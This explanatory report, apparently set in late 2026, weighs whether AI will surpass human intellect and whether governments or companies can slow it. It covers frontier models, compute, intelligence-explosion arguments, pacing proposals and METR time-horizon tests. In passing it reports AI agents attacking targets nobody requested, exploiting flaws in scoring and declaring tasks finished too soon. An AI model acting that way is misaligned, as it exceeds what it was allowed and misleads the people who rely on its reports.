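# Whether AI will surpass human intellect, and whether governments and companies can slow it

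## What the two questions ask, and how AI systems are made

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks people do by thinking, such as translating a text, writing a program or proving a theorem. Two questions recur in the debate about its future: whether AI will surpass human intellect and take over intellectual work, and whether governments or companies can slow or control its development.

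The answers depend on each other. How much is worth sacrificing to slow AI depends on how capable AI may become, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, changed his position for this reason. Ball recounts in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) that Amodei considers a 2023 open letter calling for a pause premature, because that year's models could not act as coherent agents, deceive people or run cyberattacks. By September 2026 he wanted slower progress, because AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI and a swarm of agents belonging to Anthropic's rival OpenAI had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

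How governments and companies can slow AI depends on how developers build it. Officials can count chips and data centres, but a better training method is harder to track because people can share it by email.

### The leading models in December 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Three American companies offer the strongest publicly available ones. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. China is the other main producer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, lists Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent, along with models from France, Canada, South Korea and Switzerland.

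The strongest models work as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser. GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of OpenAI's current model, can fill in forms, update customer records, and install and test software by operating what is on the screen, according to InfoQ (2026). In an example from Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), engineers on Google's Chrome browser used Gemini 4 Argon to untangle a folder of roughly 6 million lines of old code and did months of restructuring in weeks. Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes before its release, and it put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours of work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

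The leading AI companies have models of similar ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index. In September, its *AI software progress* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. With a gap that small, a company that slowed down alone could fall behind within a release or two.

### Four claims about surpassing people

People who say that AI "surpasses human intellect" may mean that it beats people on some tasks, matches them across intellectual work, greatly exceeds the best human minds, or replaces people in jobs. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

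AI clearly beats people on some tasks. Chess programs have done so since the 1990s, and the list now extends far beyond games with fixed rules. ARC-AGI-3 tests players on navigating unfamiliar environments and solving problems there. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of its levels, according to a test organiser quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Human-level AI is AI that does intellectual tasks about as well as people. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and the headline of Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* included the words "Now in the AGI era". There is no standard test for it. Each survey or study sets its own, so two researchers can agree about what AI systems can do but disagree about when they will reach human level. Testing is difficult because the systems' abilities are uneven, or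 "jagged", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them. The report's evidence, which ends in late 2025, showed systems that answered expert science questions but miscounted objects in a picture and failed to recover from basic errors during long tasks. Newer models still have the last weakness to some extent. Keverenge reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some of these testers had missed late improvements.

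The time horizon is one attempt to measure this kind of staying power. It is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The evaluation organisation METR found a horizon of 2 seconds for a 2019 model and about 17 hours in April 2026, an increase of about fifteen doublings in some seven years. Globaia reports these figures along with METR's warning that measurements above 16 hours are less reliable. The measure is based mainly on software tasks, so it is a much better guide to how long a job an AI can sustain than to how many kinds of job it can do.

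Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every domain, a definition close to the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014. A system could match ordinary professionals in every field and still fall well short of superintelligence. Some theorists expect superintelligence to follow soon after such a system, because a machine as good as its designers at designing AI could improve itself, while others expect obstacles.

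Whether AI replaces workers depends on cost, legal requirements, liability and client preference as well as ability. A hospital may have to keep a doctor's signature on a prescription however good the software is, and a client may pay for a human negotiator. Jobs can also disappear without any general human-level system, because an employer may need only a program that does an occupation's main task well enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment in early evidence, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

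### How developers make a frontier model

The models above are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set those strengths are called weights, and they make up the trained model. The model gains its skills through training; programmers do not write them by hand. During training, a computer runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for billions or trillions of examples.

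The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the process in stages. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning text, images and other data from across the internet. Pre-training then uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge but little polish. In post-training, developers refine the base model with selected examples of good work and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards can come from human raters or, for mathematics and code, from automatic checks of whether the answer is right, which make this training easier to scale.

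Running the finished model, called inference, also takes a lot of computing power, particularly since developers taught models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more data, but by the start of 2026 gains were coming increasingly from post-training and from extra computing during inference. A rule that covered only pre-training would therefore miss part of what now improves models.

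Compute is the field's word for computing power, which comes from chips, data centres and electricity. Engineers measure the compute of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip doing 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about 3,200 years to complete such a run, while 100,000 of them at full speed would take under twelve days. Few organisations can afford this much compute, because assembling what a leading system requires from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

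### More compute and better algorithms

Progress comes partly from using more compute and partly from using it better. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* combines the two in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

A company that doubles its compute and also finds methods three times as efficient has six times the effective compute it had before.

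How fast methods improve is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates under which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. In the Epoch AI article, which gives his personal view, Anson Ho guesses that it falls tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The range is wide because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use and benchmarks quickly stop being useful.

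These rates matter for regulation by compute threshold, a legal limit or trigger based on the compute used to train a model. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to produce today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, three years later it is about 4 × 10²⁴; if it falls tenfold a year, it is 10²³. A threshold left at 10²⁶ would then miss models that have the ability but were trained with less compute. The requirement may fall even faster for abilities that someone has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) analysed models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that the compute needed to match an existing ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to work on superintelligence, published the analysis.

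However, catching up is easier than leading. One cheap way to catch up is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation spreads existing abilities but cannot by itself advance the frontier. Some improvements in method also deliver their full benefit only at large scale. In one comparison that Ho cites, the transformer, the design behind most current models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If many advances depend on scale in this way, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress at the frontier. Ho finds the argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky, and attributes much of the measured progress to better data.

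AI now contributes to both sources of progress by doing some of the engineering. Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Research also involves choosing questions and waiting for experiments, so the figure alone is not enough to tell how much sooner the next model will arrive.

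### Where a limit could apply

Each part of the process gives a government or company a different place to intervene, and each leaves a gap.

| Part | Possible restriction | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Limits on sales, exports, construction or power supply | Chips already sold; training spread across many sites |
| Data | Copyright, privacy and contract rules | Data already collected; artificial data |
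| Training runs | A compute threshold, or a company's decision not to start | The same ability reached with less compute |
| Weights | Security against theft; a decision not to publish | Copies already downloaded |
| Inference and use | Rules on access, filters, withdrawal of a product | The developer's own use of the model |

Publishing a model's weights is the hardest of these steps to reverse, because the developer cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily than they could if the model ran only on the company's servers. Several of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights.

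The table does not include ideas. A government can restrict what a laboratory publishes, but researchers change employers and rivals often reach the same method independently. Compute is therefore a more practical target for regulation, although limits on it become less effective as methods improve.

### Pausing, pacing, banning and controlling use

Proposals to "slow AI" differ in what they would stop. A pause halts the development of more capable models, for a set time or until conditions are met. The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, would instead have companies stop when an evaluation showed sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

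Pacing limits the speed of capability gains without halting them. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement did not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories wanted an "option to buy time" (reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing alone. Pacing is a milder demand than a pause but probably harder to enforce. A pause requires inspectors to know whether anyone is running a forbidden training run, and a speed limit also requires rivals to agree on how to measure capability and how much of a gain is too much.

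A ban on superintelligence would prohibit developing it but leave other AI work legal. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, launched the best-known call for a ban in October 2025, and CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories. They want it to last until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, so the ban would not necessarily be permanent. The main difficulty is that a law would have to specify which systems are forbidden before anyone has built one.

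Controls on release or use affect who can use a model but don't restrict its development. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to all users with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and offers Mythos without those safeguards to organisations it has approved. Governments can also intervene at this stage. Gangwar notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026) that government directives forced Anthropic to pull earlier versions of both. Such measures can reduce misuse, but they do little to slow capability gains while the developer can still use the model for its own coding.

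Any restraint that is not purely voluntary needs verification, which means checking that a company or country keeps to an agreed limit. Outside testers have mostly examined models before release through external interfaces, which reveal little of what a company does internally. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to an AI company's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that such assessments run continuously and produce detailed public reports at least every quarter. In September 2026, company leaders presented embedded evaluators as the first step towards pacing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, welcomed the plan, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the plan may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources,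 or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

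## Theoretical arguments that AI will or will not outgrow human intellect

The expectation that machines will overtake people is almost as old as the electronic computer. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said that once machines began to think, they would probably not take long to outstrip human powers. He argued that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing did not explain how a machine would become much cleverer than its makers. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with him as a wartime codebreaker, offered an explanation in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

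### The intelligence explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

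Most of I. J. Good's argument follows from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, since a machine that beats everyone at all intellectual work must also beat engineers at engineering. The definition leaves open whether anyone can build the first such machine, and how much better each successor would be. On the first question, Good replied to the scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that nobody needed a machine with human intelligence when people could make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine merely equal to a person would be a waste of money, but said that one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. He assumed it would contain an artificial neural network that learned by reinforcement, as frontier models do.

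On the second point, he wrote only that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues dispute this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In their models, a machine can be fully able to improve itself without setting off an explosion, because new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

### The argument in premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote the argument so that a critic has to say which step fails. In the paper's notation, AI is artificial intelligence of at least human level, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

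1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters", which excludes disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

Two arguments support the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine made of parts that obey physical laws, so engineers could in principle simulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. A critic can answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too long to copy.

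The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level system. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing more of it does not create geniuses. Chalmers argues that machine learning is different because developers can usually improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

The third premise contains Good's argument and is the most open to challenge. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, under which an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain in one generation instead yielded 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, all the generations together would add only about 21%. Chalmers thinks the opposite pattern is more likely, because the modest gap in ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing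 nothing of importance. This comparison is weak support because it shows how much a clever designer can achieve at one moment, but not whether the next improvement will be as easy to find.

Critics have focused on this premise. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the idea of machines quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions". François Chollet, an AI researcher, expects constraints on self-improvement or diminishing returns to prevent AI from rapidly escaping human control, according to a summary in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

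Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, might choose not to build the next system, though he was not confident that they would make that choice. When he raised the matter at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

### Speed, copying and size

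Bostrom (2009) argues in *Superintelligence* that machines could have better designs and learning methods than brains, but that their physical differences from brains would give them advantages even without these. An artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. A copy of a machine can also start work with everything its predecessors knew, while a human researcher needs decades of schooling. Amara's transcript of a later talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, adds that a brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse.

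Hardware speeds do not show that any AI will think a million times faster than a human, a speed at which it would get through a century of thought in under an hour. A transistor switches billions of times a second and a neuron fires at most about 200 times, but the brain's neurons work in parallel, and a large model needs a vast number of arithmetic steps to produce a single word. Good had already noticed this, and concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel". The argument from copying is better supported, because companies already run many copies of each model at once. The available computing power limits how many they can run.

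Bostrom concludes that AI will probably go from human level to superintelligence much faster than it reaches human level. In one scenario, a "seed AI" rewrites itself in ever shorter cycles and reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours. Fast, numerous AI researchers would do more research, but whether each cycle is shorter than the last depends on how much harder the research becomes.

### A simple growth model

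Let A stand for AI capability and suppose that it grows according to

dA/dt = c · A^(1+k)

The constant c sets the pace. The exponent k combines two opposing effects: better AI does more research, but the remaining ideas are harder to find. If they cancel out, k is zero and A doubles at regular intervals. For any k, each doubling takes 2^(−k) times as long as the one before.

With k = 0.3, each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the last, so even infinitely many doublings would take only about 5.3 times as long as the first. With k = −0.3, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last, and the total time grows without limit. If the first doubling takes one year, the totals are as follows.

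| k | 32-fold gain (5 doublings) | 1,024-fold gain (10) | Roughly million-fold gain (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.4 years | 4.7 years | 5.2 years |
| 0 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| −0.3 | 7.9 years | 30 years | 273 years |

The "speed explosion", an older thought experiment that Chalmers recounts, is the case k = 1. If machines doubled computing speed every two years of their own working time, successive doublings would take two calendar years, then one, then six months, and so on, and speed would become infinite after four years.

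If k is negative, growth slows, but A still eventually passes any fixed level, including the human level. In the table, it rises 32-fold within eight years. A has a ceiling only if returns diminish more strongly, as with the shrinking percentages in the example above. The sign of k therefore mainly affects how much time people would have to react.

Economists derive k from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general:

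dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant and R is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research and R rises in proportion to A^η, the exponent on A becomes 1 − β + λη, so k = λη − β. Researchers usually report the ratio r = λη/β, known as the returns to research. When r is above 1, k is positive, and doubling the total research effort more than doubles the AI research force.

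### Recent estimates

Cunningham and colleagues use reported gains in engineers' productivity to estimate the strength of the feedback. Their "total elasticity", which is 1 + k in the notation above, is the sum of two effects. The first is the direct effect of existing methods on the search for new ones. The second is a loop in which better methods make models more capable, and more capable models speed up the discovery of better methods. The strength of the loop is the product of its two links. For example, if a 1% improvement in methods raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%, the loop contributes 0.4. Progress then accelerates if the direct effect is 0.7, for a total of 1.1, but slows if it is 0.5, for a total of 0.9.

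The paper calibrates its model by measuring capability on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9%, which implies that progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration. The figure has risen lately, so the paper does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The paper calls the calculation "back-of-the-envelope", and it depends on engineers correctly judging how much AI helps them.

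Another calibration, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), comes out almost exactly at the threshold. The paper separates two kinds of progress that most models merge. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. Neither can make up for the other, because the tasks that still need people limit progress if only efficiency improves, and a fixed stock of chips is spread more thinly across tasks if only capability improves. Unlike older models, this one does not imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

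The slower of the two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency, determines the overall pace. Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and on efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that drew each input at random from its range, progress kept accelerating on its own, with no extra chips or people, 49% of the time.

The growth model shows that this leaves very different outcomes possible. In units chosen so that β is 1, k is r − 1. If efficiency is the slower kind, as it was in 80% of the draws, the central estimate for that case gives a k of 0.07, and the whole series of doublings takes about 21 times as long as the first. At the bottom of the interval, each doubling takes nearly one and a half times as long as the one before. At the top, each takes about a third as long as the one before, and the series ends soon after the first doubling.

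The trouble lies partly in the data. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and this input accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs, more than all the others combined. Epoch AI considers the numbers behind some earlier analyses too conservative. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes further problems. Counting published papers on a topic, a common way to measure research effort, misses ideas borrowed from elsewhere. Language models, for instance, use a type of connection that owes much to work on computer vision.

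The equation may also be wrong at such speeds. Jones designed it for whole economies, in which research inputs grow by a few per cent a year, and it puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. It therefore implies that infinitely many excellent researchers would finish all of AI research immediately, when in fact they would still have to wait for their experiments. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) addresses part of this problem by adding a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. Training, testing and deploying a successor all take time, and a long delay slows the process even when each generation is much better than the last.

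A few generations of improvement would not prove that k is positive. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of self-improving systems, points out that an AI can get better at improving AI for several rounds without the gains compounding, particularly if each new version takes more resources to check than the last.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI research depends on training models and measuring the results, which requires chips. A million AI systems doing this research in the same data centre might spend most of their time waiting for chips. This is the strongest objection to a fast intelligence explosion, because it can hold even if the systems are better researchers than any human.

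Ho and Whitfill estimate that from late 2022 OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training methods for language models became roughly three times as efficient each year. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort and labour for one-third, these rates put r just below 1. If AI multiplies the labour but the chips stay fixed, only the labour third of the effort can grow, and r falls to about 0.3. Counting only labour's share pushes all their estimates below 1, including those from published papers that began above it. If no amount of thought can replace experiments, the feedback fails whatever r is.

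Tests of how far researchers can substitute for compute have been inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found in their baseline estimate that they can do so fairly easily. The result depends on how the calculation treats the growing size of frontier experiments, and Tadepalli cites the same paper for the possibility that researchers and compute are strong complements. The 49% figure does not account for this bottleneck, because its model counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers and leaves out what they would need for experiments and for training their successors.

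Those who expect an intelligence explosion reply that a fixed stock of chips could support ever faster research, because algorithmic improvements have historically let developers run both experiments and training with less compute (Eth and Davidson, 2025, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*). This argument works for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but it is weaker for methods such as the transformer, because their full benefit appears only at large scale and confirming it takes a training run close to frontier size.

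### Whether intelligence is one scale

The growth model represents capability as a single number. AI abilities are uneven across tasks, and many psychologists doubt that a single scale can measure even human abilities. If intelligence is not a single quantity, the claim that a machine has more of it than people do may have no clear meaning.

Chalmers answers with a version of the argument that does not rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can build better programmers. It also requires a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If both conditions hold, the second ability rises with the first. The link can be indirect, since an AI that excels only at programming might write a different system that excels at chemistry.

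This makes the argument valid, but whether the link holds becomes a factual question with a different answer for each field. Cunningham and colleagues' model separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to optimise AI systems, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate sharply with little effect on broad ones. An AI that can test a faster training method thousands of times a day gets no such feedback on a peace negotiation. An explosion in AI research would therefore be much better evidence that AI will surpass humans at mathematics or engineering than at political judgement.

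The lack of a common scale also weakens the estimates of k. One advance might let a company run twice as many copies of the same model, and another might produce a model that solves problems no earlier one could. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls it "frustratingly" unclear how a single A should weigh such gains against each other. Ho and Whitfill write that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote passable paragraphs, would arguably change very little.

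### Whether current systems lack something essential

A more practical objection is that the present type of AI cannot reach human level, however much developers scale it up. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He argues that because language models learn mainly by predicting text, they lack a proper grasp of the physical world and cannot plan reliably. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he called for systems built around a "world model", which predicts how a situation will develop and how an action would change it. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models.

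Progress since 2022 has made the strong form of this objection hard to defend. Language models given further training with reinforcement learning now carry out tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved open problems in mathematics and physics. A weaker form is still defensible, because agents still have lapses on long tasks, and these would matter a great deal in research that runs for months without supervision. In Tadepalli's terms, a missing ability would leave a set of tasks to people, which would hold back the whole loop until AI could do them.

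A limit on current AI designs would not necessarily last, because human researchers could find the missing design with AI's help, and Chalmers's premises do not depend on any particular architecture. He gives the same reply to Hubert Dreyfus, who held that no rule-following program could reproduce human thought, and to Roger Penrose, who held that the brain exploits quantum processes beyond ordinary computation. Even if they were right, engineers might build machines that worked the way the brain does. John Searle objected that a perfect imitation of a mind might understand nothing, but a system that produces superhuman science would change the world whether or not it understood what it was doing. LeCun also expects machines to surpass people eventually, so he disagrees with Good's successors about the route and the timing.

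### Physical limits

With k = 0.3 and a first doubling of one year, the equation makes A infinite after 5.3 years. No physical quantity can become infinite, so k must fall at some point. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics, or a finite supply of energy, rule out endless growth. But he argues that the limit is probably far above human intelligence, since it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently stopped just short of it. The gap between neurons and transistors that Bostrom describes also suggests that the limit is far above us.

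Practical limits could end an acceleration in AI progress long before physical limits do. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has so far relied on continued growth in compute, which shortages of power or capital may restrict. Such a shortage could still come too late to keep AI below human level, because capability that doubles five times before stalling has already grown 32-fold.

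### Why the theory gives no dates

The human brain proves that matter can produce human-level intelligence, and nothing known in physics or biology makes that level a maximum, so it is reasonable to treat superintelligence as possible. The growth model describes when AI research would accelerate towards it without more people or chips. Neither argument establishes the pace, c, or the date when AI takes over enough of the research for the model to apply.

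Theorists who have named dates have a poor record. Among the forecasts Chalmers lists, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 in an early essay he later disowned. Cautious judgments have not been reliable either. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and two years later neural networks began the run of successes that led to today's models. Bostrom, writing in 2009, declined to choose between timelines of a couple of decades, many decades and centuries.

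More elaborate models have not solved the problem. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models AI researchers that each think at 120 times human speed, but warns against putting much faith in the specific numbers. Better input data would help more than refining the equations. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

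## Tests and experiments comparing AI with people

To measure how capable AI is today and how fast it is improving, researchers give AI systems and people the same work and compare the results. The best-known of these comparisons is METR's time horizon, which expresses an AI's ability as the length of task it can complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. When it has no reliable times, it often uses an expert's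 estimate.

An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t. The 50% horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. The exponent b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

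For example, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two points put b at about 0.81 and determine the rest of the curve.

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
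| 8 hours | 26% |

On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of about half a minute, so the 50% figure is of little use to an employer who needs near-certain results. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

The curve also averages over large differences between tasks. Of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person would.

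### Longer horizons and wider error bars

When METR introduced the 50% horizon in 2025, it found that the measure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

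Estimates of individual models' time horizons have become less certain as models have improved. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the test set had few very long tasks, and that METR had more often guessed how long those would take a person. A model that completes nearly every task in a set could be slightly or vastly better than the set requires. Statistical choices also matter more. Correcting one modelling error cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

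The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's average leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The real growth could still be faster than the measured growth if METR's strongest professionals took the hardest tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they would be for the others.

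### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score, while most jobs involve other people, unstated goals and knowledge of earlier work. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because a professional who knew the project would often need less time. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

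Another METR study examined code changes that AI agents had written for a benchmark of real software repairs. All passed the automatic tests, but the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half, according to METR's *Notes*. Unclear or badly organised code can pass a test and still cause trouble for the next programmer.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the same models' horizons inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam estimated many of the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's index instead of taking them from METR's tests. Company staff may also ask for things that nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. Even so, a gap this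 large is a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-week horizon can do an employee's job for a week.

### Contest problems

Some contests give AI and people the same problems. In 2025 OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC, the top university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The same year, systems from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, enough for a gold medal, though a few human contestants solved all six.

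By 2025, AI could compete with the world's best young programmers and mathematicians. However, contest problems are short, are known to have solutions, and have answers that judges can check. A researcher often has to work for months without knowing whether the problem has a solution.

Errors also accumulate in long projects. An agent that got each step right 97% of the time, and never noticed its mistakes, would complete 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time. In practice, agents catch some of their own mistakes, which partly explains why they can complete tasks as long as they do.

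### Experiments in AI research

Recursive self-improvement depends on how well AI does AI research. The most direct test of this ability is to give models a research question that people have just answered. The test is fair only until models learn the answer from their training data or find it online.

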